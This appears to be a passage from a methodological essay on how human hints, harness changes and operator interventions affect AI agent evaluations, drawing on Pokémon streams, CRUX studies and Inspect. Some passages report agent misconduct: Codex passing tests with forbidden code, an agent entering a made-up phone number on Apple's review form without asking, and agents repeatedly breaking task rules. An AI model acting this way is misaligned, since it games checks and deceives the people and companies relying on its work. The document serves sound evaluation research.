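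The fixed reply, "Irrelevant question", also suggests to the agent that the evaluators have hidden nothing at that point and that its own guess will probably do. A real colleague might not know that. An agent could ask many questions just to find the blockers. That would lower its Ask-F1 but might still raise its pass rate, which is a good reason to publish both.

Evaluators can test a helper for leaks before the scored runs. They can send it vague questions, wrong guesses and requests for the whole solution, then check whether its replies reveal more than each message justified.

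### Who decides what counts as near

One argument for graded hints is that an unaided score of zero reveals little about how close a model is to succeeding. In OpenAI's August 2025 test, gpt-5-thinking-mini scored zero on four of the five scenarios without help. With a rough plan, it solved three of those four, which suggests that it was closer to solving those three than the fourth. Elicitation is meant to give this kind of early warning.

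The objection is that the author of the hints decides what "closer" means. Suppose that evaluators test two agents on the library task with two hints, alone and together. The success rates are invented:

| Help | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 5% |
| "The task is about visits, not loans." | 55% | 10% |
| "The figures are in the annual reports." | 10% | 55% |
| Both hints | 85% | 85% |

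If the ladder begins with the hint about visits, Agent A needs one hint to pass more than half the time and Agent B needs two. If it begins with the hint about the annual reports, Agent B looks closer to solving the task. Giving every agent the same hints in the same order makes the test consistent, but the order can still favour one agent.

Similarly, in Cybench a different model came first on each of the three scores. Claude 3.5 Sonnet led without guidance, GPT-4o led with it, and o1-preview answered the largest share of the questions but found the flag in only 10% of tasks, with or without guidance. Whether o1-preview was close to solving the rest depends on whether the questions covered the hard parts.

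OpenAI's hints also favour agents that are good at execution. OpenAI said the online retailer scenario was difficult because the agent had to explore to find the weak points, carry out its actions against realistic systems, and work out the right order. The hints named the relevant parts of the network and their rough order, which removed much of the exploring and planning but left the execution. An agent that executes well but explores badly would therefore look much closer to success than one with the opposite strengths.

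Milestones have the same weakness. OpenAI left out some necessary milestones because they were hard to detect, and it warned that the rest were only a rough measure of progress. An agent can also reach a milestone without having the skill that milestone is meant to measure. ChatGPT agent found one piece of login information more often than other models did, but OpenAI thought the agent had probably guessed it instead of completing the previous step.

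Evaluators can reduce the author's influence by testing hints separately as well as in sequence, as in the table above. The number of runs grows quickly, since five hints have 32 possible combinations. With fewer runs, evaluators can have a second expert write another set of hints without seeing the first, then check whether the same agent still performs best. They can also drop the word "near" from the finding and report that the agent "solved four of five scenarios when given a rough plan". Readers can judge that claim for themselves if the plan is public.

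Evaluators could test whether hinted success predicts unaided success by keeping the scenarios private and unchanged and running each new model on them without help. If later models first solve the scenarios on which earlier ones needed the fewest hints, that would give some support to the idea that needing fewer hints means being closer to unaided success. If the order in which models solve the scenarios is unrelated to the number of hints, the hints may still show what kind of help a model can use, but they can't give early warning of what models will soon do unaided.

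## Help built into the harness: the Pokémon runs and later benchmarks

Help built into the harness is harder to notice than a planned hint that someone has to send, because every later run gets it without anyone stepping in. Suppose the group running the library task sees its agent overlook the annual reports and adds a line to the standard prompt saying that cities often publish visitor figures in them. The operators can truthfully report no interventions in the next run, even though the agent had the hint from the start.

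Developers routinely improve harnesses like this, and some now automate the work. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026) describes systems that examine an agent's failures, propose a change to the harness and test it. Developers can store a successful patch in an archive of variants, have a small program pick a suitable harness for each task, or merge the patch into the default harness, where it applies to all later runs, even on tasks that never had the problem.

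Testing a patch on other tasks can show whether it is general. In *Self-Harness* (2026), a model proposes small changes to its own harness, and the system keeps only those that improve performance on held-out tasks without unacceptably worsening other results. How much this proves depends on the held-out tasks. A maze-solving tool will look general if the developers test it only on other mazes from the same game.

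### Gemini's first run

In March 2025 Joel Zhang, a software engineer with no ties to Google, set up a live stream of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro playing Pokémon Blue. In this 1996 Game Boy game, the player explores towns, caves and mazes, catches creatures and battles with them. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report on the model, describes the project, Gemini Plays Pokémon. Zhang was still developing the harness and changed it whenever the agent got into difficulty. The agent finished the game on 2 May, after 813 hours.

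Zhang described the harness in *Gemini Plays Pokemon* (2025), his page about the project. On each turn, a program took a screenshot, drew a grid over it and read facts such as the player's position from the game's memory. Gemini received all this and either chose buttons to press or passed the problem to a specialised agent. About every 100 actions, a summary replaced the older messages. Every 25 turns, a second copy of Gemini criticised the latest play and suggested what to do next. These suggestions drew on what the model had learned in training and were often wrong. Zhang had considered giving the agent a published walkthrough but decided this would be unfair.

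Zhang denied that his interventions were cheating. He wrote that they had improved the agent's general decision-making and, with one exception, were never specific hints. The exception was telling the agent that the player must talk to a guard twice to get an item called the Lift Key. Zhang did this because he considered the requirement a bug, which was gone in the later Pokémon Yellow. It was still a task-specific hint, since the fact is useful nowhere else. Zhang could defend it as a repair to a faulty task, but people who played Pokémon Blue had to get past the same bug.

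Zhang gave at least one other hint. According to Julian Bradshaw's *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?* (2025), the agent became so confused in a maze that Zhang told it to stay on floor B3F and solve it. The agent refused and left the floor. Zhang said he never gave instructions about particular places, but this was one.

Other changes are harder to classify. Zhang edited the prompt to discourage the agent from planning routes across several floors, because it had started to hallucinate. That advice applies to any building in the game, so it is closer to a general fix. The Decoder's *Google's reasoning LLM Gemini 2.5 Pro beats Pokémon Blue* reports that he also limited the agent's use of escape items, which take the player out of a cave. The limit might only have corrected a bad habit, but it also revealed to the agent that leaving was not the solution.

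### The "hard-stuck" rule

For the second run, Zhang promised not to intervene unless the agent became "hard-stuck due to a system limitation", in which case he would make the necessary improvements and reset the run. He warned that weeks might pass before he considered a situation hard-stuck.

Resetting after every change is the best part of this rule, because an agent that finishes has then used the same version of the harness throughout. In the first run, a tool added in the third week helped an agent that had played for two weeks without it, so no single version produced the result. The long wait also gives the agent time to recover by itself.

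The trigger still depends on Zhang's judgment of whether the agent is permanently stuck and whether the system is to blame. If an agent walks into the same wall for two weeks, the harness may be failing to show the wall, or the model may be failing to use that information. A developer can also fit the harness to the game by resetting often enough. A developer who succeeds on the sixth attempt, after five resets, can report a run without interventions, although five failures at the same puzzles shaped the harness. Readers would therefore need to know the number of resets and the reason for each. Zhang reset the second run once, after five days, but he did so to let viewers watch the agent alongside a new Claude run.

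The second run took 406.5 hours, almost exactly half as long as the first. Google calls it fully autonomous, which fairly describes how the agent played, but the run started with the map, specialised agents and prompts that Zhang had developed while watching an earlier agent struggle with the same game.

The two times don't show how much that help was worth. Zhang had also switched from the March version of Gemini 2.5 Pro to a newer one from May, and there was only one run of each kind. His page says in one place that the prompts and tools hadn't changed and in another that the run included "minor harness improvements". In *The PokeAgent Challenge* (Karten, Grigsby and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the same opening stretch of another Pokémon game several times with the same harness, and its times ranged from 6 hours 25 minutes to 20 hours 45 minutes. Luck may even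 out over a whole game, but a twofold difference between two single runs is weak evidence. But the second run included a difficult optional dungeon, the Seafoam Islands, that the first had bypassed, so the agent's progress may have improved by more than the totals suggest.

### How general were the tools?

Zhang's claim that he gave only general help depends mostly on three additions: the map, the pathfinder and the boulder agent.

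The agent received the map as text, and it showed only places the agent had already explored. A record of places visited would help in almost any game, and in the library task it could be a list of pages already opened. But Zhang's software read the layout from the memory of Pokémon Blue, so another game would need new code. The map, together with markings on the screenshot that showed where the player could walk, also saved the agent from working out the layout from the picture.

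The pathfinder was another copy of Gemini, instructed to plan a route by reasoning alone. Zhang introduced it on 14 April, and it got the agent through the maze on floor B3F. The agent then used it in other places, including the Safari Zone, where the number of steps is limited, and a long maze on Route 13. Google reports that it usually found paths of up to 50 actions, and in extreme cases 150. The model still did the reasoning, but Zhang had noticed that the agent needed to treat route-finding as a separate problem, and had suggested a way to solve it. His page mentions breadth-first search, a standard method that explores all the squares one step away, then all those two steps away, and so on until it reaches the goal. The pathfinder was free to choose another method.

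The boulder agent was narrower. Zhang added it for puzzles in a cave called Victory Road, where the player has to push boulders into the right places. It was also a copy of Gemini, and it tried out sequences of pushes in its reasoning before the main agent acted. Zhang wrote that Gemini could occasionally solve these puzzles without it, but less reliably. The boulder agent also solved puzzles in the Seafoam Islands, which is the best evidence that it was more than a fix for one cave. The first run had finished the game without going there, so the puzzles were new and the test was unplanned.

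All three tools were therefore more general than an instruction such as "stay on floor B3F". But all this evidence comes from Pokémon Blue, the game Zhang built them for. A boulder agent would be useless in most other games, so it is close to METR's tradeoff category, where a repair that works on one task may not suit others.

### Claude's long stall

Zhang got the idea from Claude Plays Pokémon, a stream by Anthropic employee David Hershey. Claude 3.7 Sonnet played Pokémon Red, which is almost identical to Blue. By April 2025, Gemini had got nearly twice as far in the game with about 68,000 actions, compared with Claude's 215,000, and Google employees promoted this as a success for their model.

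Bradshaw compared the two harnesses and concluded that the results were weak evidence of which model was better. Both agents got screenshots with extra markings, facts from the game's memory, a way to save notes, help with finding paths and a second copy of the model as a critic. But Gemini also had more detailed text labels and the text map. Hershey said he had deliberately avoided building the best possible harness for beating the game. When someone asked Zhang why Gemini was doing so much better, he answered, "Better framework, in my opinion."

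Bradshaw thought Claude's navigation tool was arguably better than Gemini's because it reliably moved the player to any valid square on the screen. A reader replied that Claude still had to find its own way around any area larger than the screen, while Gemini's pathfinder could plan a route halfway across a map, as long as the agent had already explored it. Two harnesses that both list "pathfinding" among their tools may therefore give very different amounts of help.

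By then Claude had been stuck for about 500 hours and 97,000 actions. According to *Research Notes* (2025), an account of experiments by an anonymous friend of Bradshaw's, it was looping around a cave called Mt. Moon. More than 100 times, it had entered the cave, got lost, dug its way back to the start and tried again. To make progress it had to cut down a particular tree, but it couldn't tell that tree from the others around it.

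A label on the tree would probably have ended the stall, but two operators applying Zhang's rule in good faith could reach opposite decisions about whether Claude was "hard-stuck due to a system limitation". One could argue that the harness failed to show the agent something that any human player can see. The other could argue that recognising the tree was part of playing the game and Claude couldn't do it.

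The friend also tried Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 with largely the same harness, and doubted that Gemini was meaningfully better than Claude. The friend suspected that if Gemini was better, it might be because it could recognise the tree. This was an informal impression from a few unfinished runs.

Even a shared harness needed small adjustments. The basic software showed Claude the game state in its tool results, but o3 didn't reliably read information there, so the friend had to send o3 the same information in a separate message. Giving every model the same software would have put o3 at a disadvantage that had nothing to do with Pokémon.

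### Making up for a weakness, or doing the task

Zhang defended the map on the grounds that people build a mental map as they play, which language models couldn't yet do by themselves. *Research Notes* similarly argues that fair help should make up for things the model clearly wasn't built for, such as long-term memory and good vision, while leaving it to reason and make most decisions. In the terms of school testing, memory and vision would be access skills, and planning over hundreds of hours would be the target skill.

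Without such help, evaluators in 2025 would have learned very little about planning, because an agent that can't get out of the first room can't show whether it can pursue a goal for a month. According to Bradshaw, models from all three companies had trouble leaving the bedroom where the game begins. They would walk towards a bed or a plant, mistaking it for the staircase.

The argument against the tools is that seeing, remembering and finding one's way make up much of the game. Google's report supports this for vision. For part of a run, Zhang removed all images and left the agent with only the text, and it played roughly as well. So Gemini played mostly by reading a description that software had prepared. *Orak* (2025), a benchmark of video games, found the same pattern in Pokémon Red, where Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 83.3 both with text alone and with text and images.

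With enough engineering, a program can finish the game without a language model. Readers commenting on Bradshaw's article mention a conventional program that did so in 1 hour 48 minutes in 2017, faster than the human record at the time. That result reflects the programmers' skill, and each tool added to a language model's harness makes the model's result depend a little more on the programmers' work too.

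Both positions make sense, because they concern different abilities. The map and the text are acceptable if the question is whether a model can keep pursuing a goal through hundreds of hours of setbacks, but not if it is whether the model can play from the screen, as people do. Zhang asked viewers not to treat the project as a benchmark, because Gemini and Claude had different tools and received different information.

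### Changing one thing at a time

Suppose that two models try a short version of the library task. Each does so with a plain harness and again with one that keeps a list of every page the agent has opened. The success rates are invented:

| | Plain harness | Harness with page list |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20% | 80% |
| Model B | 40% | 60% |

Model B is better with the plain harness and Model A is better with the list, perhaps because A tends to forget where it has been. Each column compares the models under the same conditions, and each row shows how much the list helps one model. If evaluators test only Model A with the list and Model B without it, they see 80% against 40% and can't tell whether the model or the list made the difference. The comparison between the Claude and Gemini streams had this problem, and so did the comparison between Gemini's two runs, in which both the harness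 and the model version changed.

One solution is to give every model a plain harness. In *VideoGameBench*, Zhang, Griffiths and colleagues (2025) had models play ten 1990s games using only the raw screen and a short description of the aims and controls. They banned visual overlays, data from the game's memory, game-specific hints and human intervention, but let the agent keep notes. To check that the screen contained enough information, they had a person complete the first levels of a few games through the same interface.

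Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first, completing an average of 0.48% of each game. It struggled to reach even the first checkpoint in Pokémon Crystal, although it had finished the similar Pokémon Blue on Joel Zhang's stream. The researchers attribute this to their stricter rules, which is plausible, but the harness was not the only difference. They also used a different game, gave each model one run per game and stopped runs that made too little progress, while the stream continued for weeks.

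The ban makes the comparison fair, but when every model scores close to zero, the comparison can't show which is better at anything beyond the first few minutes. This has since become less of a problem. Anthropic announced in 2026 that Claude Fable 5 had finished Pokémon FireRed with a minimal harness and only screenshots. It published no step count, cost or code, according to *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased*, a blog post from July 2026. The blogger built a similar harness and ran Fable 5 once through the opening part of the game. It won the first badge in 1,785 turns, at a cost of $65.40.

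Even that harness drew on earlier failures. In a previous run, a small model wrote in its notes that movement failed in every direction, then relied on that note for more than 1,800 turns. The blogger added a rule to the prompt telling the agent to treat its notes as guesses and retest them. Unlike the boulder agent, this rule would help on almost any long task, but Fable 5 still benefited from another model's mistake.

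A plain harness also can't remove what a model learned about the game in training. The prompt told Fable 5 not to rely on its memory of Pokémon, yet it wrote down the city and the person to visit for an errand 141 turns before the game gave it the parcel to deliver. The three secret games in *VideoGameBench* are a better safeguard, because models are less likely to have read a walkthrough for games whose names nobody has published.

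The alternative is to give every model the same helpful harness. Karten and colleagues argue that earlier Pokémon projects mixed up the model's abilities with the harness's. They describe each system by how it represents the game, its tools, its memory, the feedback it gets and any extra training the model has had. They then ran five models in one harness from the start of Pokémon Emerald to the first badge. Google's Gemini 3 Flash was fastest, averaging about 2 hours 24 minutes, while an average human player needed 1 hour 22 minutes.

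These times compare models that all have a lot of help. The harness includes a conventional pathfinding program and specialised agents for battles and puzzles. In the competition that accompanied the benchmark, no leading model made more than trivial progress without a sophisticated harness. The ranking could therefore change if the tools were removed, as it does in the invented table.

Joel Zhang later made a similar comparison in *Gemini 3 Pro vs 2.5 Pro in Pokemon Crystal*, which describes a race between the two models in his own harness. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Google AI Agent Achieves Pokémon Victory with “Operation Zombie Phoenix”* reports that Gemini 3 Pro collected all 16 badges and beat the game's hidden final opponent, while Gemini 2.5 Pro got four badges. Each model had only one run, but the gap is large. Zhang originally developed the harness around the weaknesses of Gemini 2.5 Pro,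 so any bias in it probably favoured that model.

Once several models can reach the same goal, evaluators need a finer measure than completion. In *SpeedrunBench* (2026), three models reached the first badge in Pokémon Blue. Claude Opus 5 took about 160,000 frames of game time, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol about 283,000 and xAI's Grok 4.6 about 477,000. Measuring speed also makes the tools matter more, because a pathfinder that saves time improves the score even if the agent would have reached the goal without it.

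Testing one model with two harnesses shows how much the harness contributes to the score. In another invented example, the organisers of a puzzle benchmark publish two scores for the same model. It solves 60% of the puzzles with the standard harness that every model gets, and 95% with a harness in which the model's maker has changed only how the software stores and summarises earlier steps.

Because the model was the same in both runs, the difference of 35 percentage points suggests that most of its failures with the standard harness came from how the software handled earlier steps. Which score to use depends on what is being measured. The 95% is the better estimate of whether the model can solve these puzzles when its maker chooses the software. The 60% is better for comparing it with another company's model, because both models then had the same harness. Comparing the 95% with a rival's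 standard score would repeat the mistake of the 2025 Pokémon contest.

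## Counting interventions in two open-world evaluations

Anyone judging the Pokémon runs has to search streams, blog posts and readers' comments to find out what help the agents got. Two evaluations published in 2026 are easier to check, because the researchers listed their own interventions in both. They come from CRUX (Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations), which Kapoor and colleagues set up. In one, an agent got an app into Apple's App Store. In the other, agents failed to write AI research papers good enough for a leading conference.

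### Publishing an app

Kapoor and colleagues asked an agent to develop and publish a simple iPhone app. They kept the app simple because they mainly wanted to test the work around the code, such as setting up accounts and credentials, filling in Apple's forms, posting a privacy policy and getting through Apple's review. The run would count as a success if the app was published. They also counted manual interventions, separating the unavoidable ones from those caused by the agent's limitations.

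The agent was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 running in OpenClaw, a general-purpose harness. It had a virtual Mac and accounts with Apple, Gmail and GitHub. The team spent about eight person-hours and $50 on the set-up and did two dry runs, which stopped short of Apple's submission system. In the main run, the agent built and submitted a breathing-exercise app in about 45 minutes, then waited ten days for Apple's approval. The total cost was about $991, of which $25 went on developing and submitting the app and nearly all the rest on checking whether Apple had replied.

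The researchers told the agent that this was an evaluation and that they would judge it on avoidable requests for human input. They added that it could freely hand some obstacles, such as CAPTCHAs, to a human. They feared that without this explanation it might not ask for help even when it should. They checked on it once a day in case it had stalled silently.

People intervened five times. The paper attributes four of the interventions to Apple's policies or to infrastructure but describes only three kinds. In an essay version, Kapoor and colleagues also mention logging in to the developer account, which seems to be the fourth.

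| Intervention | The researchers' explanation | Kind of help |
|---|---|---|
| Approving security dialogs, such as two-factor authentication | Apple blocks simulated clicks | Access that no agent could get by itself |
| Logging in to the developer account | Apple's requirements | Access |
| Restarting OpenClaw after a crash | Flaw in the set-up | System fix |
| Having the agent ask for approval before publishing | Apple's policy | Permission |
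| Suggesting that the agent reuse credentials it already had | The agent's own limitation | Hint |

Excusing the agent for the security dialogs is easy to defend, because Apple designed them to stop any program, however capable. The crash is less clear, and Kapoor and colleagues call their decision to blame it on the infrastructure a "judgment call". Someone who wanted to know whether the agent could work unattended for ten days would also count the crash, making two avoidable interventions instead of one.

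### The one avoidable intervention

At one point the agent could not find the Apple developer account credentials that the team had already supplied, and asked for help. A team member suggested reusing those credentials and completing the two-factor check. The agent briefly searched its memory for them but never tried to sign in. Instead, it found a digital key for Apple's developer site in the hidden folder where it belonged, and used the key to resume checking on the review.

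Kapoor and colleagues attribute this to poor memory management, not a capability gap, because the agent recovered once someone prompted it. They were still right to count the episode against the agent, because they had set out to test how it handled credentials, among other things, and remembering where things are is a large part of any ten-day task. METR's categories don't settle this case or the very similar one of the forgotten archive password in the library task.

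It is unclear from the logs how much the suggestion contributed, because they don't show what the agent would have done after a different reply. The agent didn't follow the suggestion, so perhaps any reply, even "please continue", would have set off the same search. Or perhaps it searched only because the message implied that the credentials were still there. If the team had saved a copy of the run at that moment, it could have resumed the copy several times each with no reply, a neutral reply and the actual suggestion.

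The agent used the key to resume monitoring, so it had apparently already submitted the app, and Apple would probably have reviewed it anyway. The result is good evidence that the agent could prepare and submit an app, but weaker evidence that it could have gotten the app published without the reminder.

### The phone number

Apple asked for a phone number on its review form. The agent entered one from a range reserved for fictional use without asking the team, and Apple approved the app. The researchers noticed only when they reviewed the logs later.

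Asking would have been more honest, but it would have worsened the agent's count by adding a sixth intervention, unless the team had excused the question. Kapoor and colleagues suspect that they encouraged the invention by telling the agent that they would judge it on avoidable requests.

Partway through the wait, the agent cut the cost of checking for Apple's reply from $35 an hour to $3 without being told to. At the original rate, ten days of checking would have cost about $8,400, and the team would probably have had to step in. A count of interventions can't distinguish this from the invented phone number, because neither adds to the count. Evaluators who publish such a count should also list the errors that nobody corrected, which in this study include a sound switch that does nothing and a store screenshot with visible formatting errors.

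Kapoor and colleagues recommend having a second agent watch for such errors as they happen. Evaluators would then have to decide whether to correct the errors it flagged. If a monitor had flagged the false phone number in time, the team would have had a good reason to correct it, because it was going to a real company. But the correction would also have removed one of the agent's mistakes from the result.

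### Writing research papers

The other study, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, August 2026), used the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. An agent worked on each question without seeing the paper, and the paper's authors then reviewed the agent's work as they would a conference submission. The researchers call this a shadow evaluation. One question was whether researchers can break a language model's persona down into traits and control them by changing the model's weights. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables is becoming less accurate because its data have changed.

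Both agents ran Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw. Each had six days, $3,000 of model credit, additional computing credit, and access to the open web, and could send drafts to AI reviewers. The human reviewers gave the persona paper 2 out of 6 ("Reject") and the paper on tables 1 out of 6 ("Strong Reject"). A score of 4 would have meant borderline acceptance.

Kirgis and colleagues decided to change the harness only in ways that applied to machine-learning research generally, and to give no guidance specific to either question. This rule resembles METR's requirement that a fix work across tasks. It prevents the team from supplying an answer, but it still allows plenty of general help. In dry runs, the agents had settled on an approach too quickly, so the team told them to spend at least 48 hours exploring before they began to write, though an AI reviewer could end this period early. That advice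 is sensible for almost any research project, but it came from watching agents fail on the same two questions, since the dry runs used the same papers.

The task descriptions may contain hints as well, although the paper reports that the human authors wrote the questions "without hinting at promising paths". The background for the question about tables lists four special features of these models and adds that a detector that doesn't use them is missing useful information. The agent tried several signals from inside the model and none worked. The reviewer, an author of the original paper, wrote that this matched his own experience. So the background may have led the agent to an approach that didn't work, although the list was broad and the agent chose which signals to try.

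### The three reported interventions

The first intervention addressed a bug in OpenClaw, which mishandled the digital signatures that Anthropic attaches to its models' reasoning and crashed the session. The team changed the harness to start a new session after each crash and direct the agent to its project files, with a short summary of the error. This is a system fix for what METR would call a spurious failure. The fix was imperfect because the agent lost some of its accumulated context with each reset. The harness reset the agent 14 times in the run on tables and five times in the persona run.

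Kirgis and colleagues doubt that the resets mattered much, because the two runs had similar failures despite very different numbers of resets. This is weak evidence with only one run per question, and the run with more resets did get the lower score. Their additional run on the question about tables supports their view better. It used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in the company's own harness, Codex, and that agent also ran underpowered experiments and made no novel contribution.

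The second intervention gave both agents 24 hours beyond the original 120-hour deadline, so the "six days" in the paper's summary include the extension. As the deadline approached, both agents had handed in drafts that their own AI reviewer rated "Weak Reject", along with lists of what they would do with more time. The team extended the deadline because it wanted to know the most the agents could do. As far as the paper reports, no fault had used up those 24 hours, so the extension was extra budget rather than a repair.

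The agents gained little from it. The persona agent spent nine hours testing a new method, which failed. The other agent submitted its final draft two hours early, and its AI reviewer again rated it "Weak Reject". Neither agent had spent half of its credit for the model.

In the third intervention, the team asked the agents to rewrite the papers more accessibly because it found the writing inscrutable. The request could apply to any paper, so it satisfies the team's rule, but the agents could tell from its timing that they had failed at something the reviewers would grade. Even after the request, the persona paper scored only 1 out of 4 for clarity, one of the reviewers' four criteria, and the other paper scored 2. The team did not correct other errors. For example, both papers exceeded the nine-page limit by running onto a tenth page, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without a review.

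Elsewhere the paper mentions more help with logistics: providing credentials and setting up the repository where the agents kept their files. It doesn't say whether this happened before or during the runs. Its summary says the agents did all the engineering "without human help", but the main text says the team patched one OpenClaw bug by hand.

The study's three interventions can't be compared with the five in the App Store study, so the lower number doesn't mean that the research agents had less help. The bug fix took effect 19 times but counts as one intervention, and the extension and the rewrite also count as one each, although each went to two agents. The App Store study counted a reminder about credentials the agent already had, while this study didn't count supplying credentials.

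### Which help depended on the result

Help is outcome-dependent if operators give it because of how good or bad the agent's work looks. The bug fix was not outcome-dependent, since the crashes would have stopped any project, good or bad. The restart, the logins and the approvals in the App Store study were not outcome-dependent either. The reminder about credentials is a borderline case. The team gave it only because the agent was stuck, but they did so because the agent asked, not because of how they judged its work.

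The extension and the rewrite were clearly outcome-dependent. The team gave more time to agents whose drafts had poor ratings, and asked for clearer writing because the writing was bad. An agent with a clear, highly rated draft would presumably have received neither.

Such help can raise the success rate but not lower it, just like rerunning only the failed attempts. If an agent would write an acceptable paper in 5% of attempts, and an extension would make 10% of the rest acceptable, the rate becomes 5% + (95% × 10%), or 14.5%.

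The additional run shows how a harness can give some of this help automatically. Whenever the GPT-5.6 Sol agent stopped with time and money left, the harness had another copy of the model review the paper, then sent the agent back to work with the review. But the run was still not a fair match for the Claude runs. The GPT-5.6 Sol agent used up its $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left, and the paper reports no extra money for it. The Claude agents got extra time when theirs was running out. If the goal was to find the most each system could do, there was as much reason to add money as to add time.

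### Why help strengthens one conclusion and weakens the other

If help never turns a success into a failure, an agent's chance of success with help is at least as high as its chance without it. A failure despite help is then evidence that the agent would also have failed alone, while a success shows only that the agent can succeed with that help.

The extension and the rewrite would have been a serious problem if the papers had been accepted, but they make the rejections more convincing. The agents got both an extra day and a reminder to write clearly, so a sceptic can't object that they needed either. This is especially important because some of the core team, as they disclose in the paper, are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. Researchers who expect an agent to fail might be tempted to give up on it early, but this team gave the agents more than it had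 promised.

The argument has limits because help can do harm, as it may have done in Cybench. The background on tables might have misled the agent, and the resets took away context, although an agent that stayed crashed would have done worse. The rejections could also be partly bad luck, since an agent whose papers were accepted half the time would still get two rejections in a row one time in four. The low scores and the reviewers' objections are more persuasive than the number of failures. The reviewers objected mostly to poor choices of data and poor reasoning rather than too little work.

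A failure also doesn't show how well the same agents would do under a good supervisor. Nobody told them to abandon their approach and start again with better data, because the study was partly testing whether they could judge when to do that.

The agent couldn't have finished without someone to approve the security dialogs, so the run can't show that it could publish an app alone. Kapoor and colleagues conclude only that the agent came close to automating the process, and they warned Apple about a possible flood of spam. The help barely weakens that warning, since a spammer could also restart a program, approve a login or remind an agent about a password. But the need for help may limit the amount of spam. If every app needed five interventions, a thousand apps would need 5,000, though the study doesn't show how many of the five would recur once the accounts were working.

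### An unguided round and a guided one

Dimitris Papailiopoulos, who co-wrote the App Store study, gave agents the kind of direction that the research agents didn't get. In *Can You Train a Computer?* (2026), he describes asking two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, to build a transformer that works as a simple computer. A transformer is the type of neural network behind language models, and this one had to run programs in SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction. The agents could train the network on examples or set its weights by hand, but they couldn't do the network's job with ordinary program code.

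In the first round, Papailiopoulos mostly left the agents alone. Both tried training and failed. Codex then passed the tests by adding forbidden code. Claude Code set the weights by hand, which was allowed, but used components that don't belong in a transformer. When Papailiopoulos asked whether the result was a real transformer, Claude Code replied that it wasn't and rebuilt it, and the new version passed.

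Papailiopoulos had already intervened once, with a question that exposed a mistake, and afterwards Claude Code had a valid solution. Neither agent had produced a network that learned to be a computer through training, which was what he most wanted to see. Kapoor and colleagues' survey oversimplifies a little when it describes this as a fully autonomous condition in which both agents failed.

In the second round he guided Claude Code with 22 messages. Twice he stopped it from breaking the rules. He also suggested splitting numbers into bytes, which reduced the network's vocabulary from about 65,000 symbols to 256. He calls this arguably the most important reason training worked. The trained network ran about 800 tests of programs it had never seen and got over 99.5% of them right.

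These two rounds show that Claude Code could do all the engineering for a working solution when an expert supplied some of the ideas. They also make it plausible that the byte suggestion was decisive. They can't show how much the guidance helped, because the rounds differed in other ways. In the second, Papailiopoulos insisted on training, and the network only had to handle numbers from −128 to 127. He had also learned from the first round what tended to go wrong. To isolate the effect of the advice, he would have needed several runs on this smaller problem without any suggestions, and several more with only the one about bytes.

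The experiment also can't show that Claude Code is better than Codex. Codex got about 26 messages in the second round, more than Claude Code, but most of them were encouragement such as "don't quit until it's solved". It was also working with numbers up to about eight million. It kept breaking the rules and never reached the required accuracy. Papailiopoulos writes that he would reject the comparison between the agents if he were reviewing the experiment as a paper. He believes Codex would have succeeded with the guidance Claude Code got, though he hasn't tested this. The message counts are another reason not to judge help by the number of interventions, since the agent with more messages got less useful help.

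### Comparing agents in later studies

Kapoor and colleagues similarly warn that their own method relies on a small number of runs, and that different groups can run nominally similar evaluations and get results that aren't comparable. Repeating an evaluation a year later is also a problem, because agents can find more on the internet by then, possibly including write-ups of the first attempt.

*Transect* (2026), an October paper about keeping long agent runs observable, takes its case study data from the shadow evaluations. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test GPT-5.6 Sol and two newer Claude models, Opus 5 and Fable 5, on a larger set of papers. For a fairer comparison with the first runs, they could give every new agent all six days from the start and put the request for clear writing in the original instructions. They would also need to rerun Opus 4.8 under those rules, because it planned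 around a shorter deadline and got the writing advice only after finishing a draft.

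## Recording help and judging a published score

The CRUX team described the help its agents received in unusual detail, but readers still have to compare two write-ups to find all five interventions in the App Store run. Operators can prevent this by filling in a short record of each intervention when it happens.

### What to write down

Suppose the research group runs the 48-hour library task again, this time leaving help to the operators' discretion. Two of their entries might look like this:

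| Field | Entry 1 | Entry 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 9 h 12 min into the run. The clock stopped for six minutes | 26 h 40 min into the run |
| Trigger | The monitor found that the browser had not responded for five minutes | The project leader read the log and saw the agent saving loan figures |
| Who acted | A technician who has not seen the correct table | The project leader, who has seen it |
| Exact content | Restarted the browser, opened no pages, and sent "The system is working again." | Sent "The task is about visits, not loans." |
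| What the agent knew before | It had saved 900 figures and was searching an archive's website | It had opened 60 annual reports that give both visits and loans. Its notes never mention the difference |
| Classification | System fix | Task-specific hint, given because the work looked wrong |
| What changed afterwards | The agent returned to the same search within two minutes | Over the next three hours, the agent replaced 1,150 loan figures with visits |

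The exact words matter because a summary such as "clarified the task" could cover anything from telling the agent to reread the instructions to naming a source. How much the hint gave away also depends on what the agent already knew. Here the agent had missed the distinction between visits and loans for more than a day before the message pointed it out. If its notes had included "check whether to use visits or loans", the message would have given away less, because it would have answered a question the agent had already raised.

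The last field gives the order of events, but the group would have to resume a saved copy of the run without the message to establish the cause.

The group should also log when somebody was watching, because a night without interventions may mean that the agent needed no help or that nobody was awake to give it.

### What Inspect records automatically

Evaluation software can fill in part of this record. UK AISI's *Agent Intervention* explains how an operator can connect to an agent running in Inspect, send it messages and interrupt it. Inspect logs each message as a user message with the source "operator", and the agent receives it at the start of its next turn. Inspect also logs an event for each interruption.

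The operator can also cancel a sample, Inspect's term for one attempt at one task. Inspect logs this as a limit that the operator imposed, and the operator chooses whether to score the work so far or treat the attempt as an error. If the evaluation leaves errors out of the total, an operator could remove a failure from the score by cancelling an attempt that is going badly and marking it as an error.

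Agents can also ask for help if the evaluators give them a tool for it. The operator's answers then come back as tool call results, so anyone who searches a log only for messages from the "operator" could miss them, even though they may contain the most useful hints.

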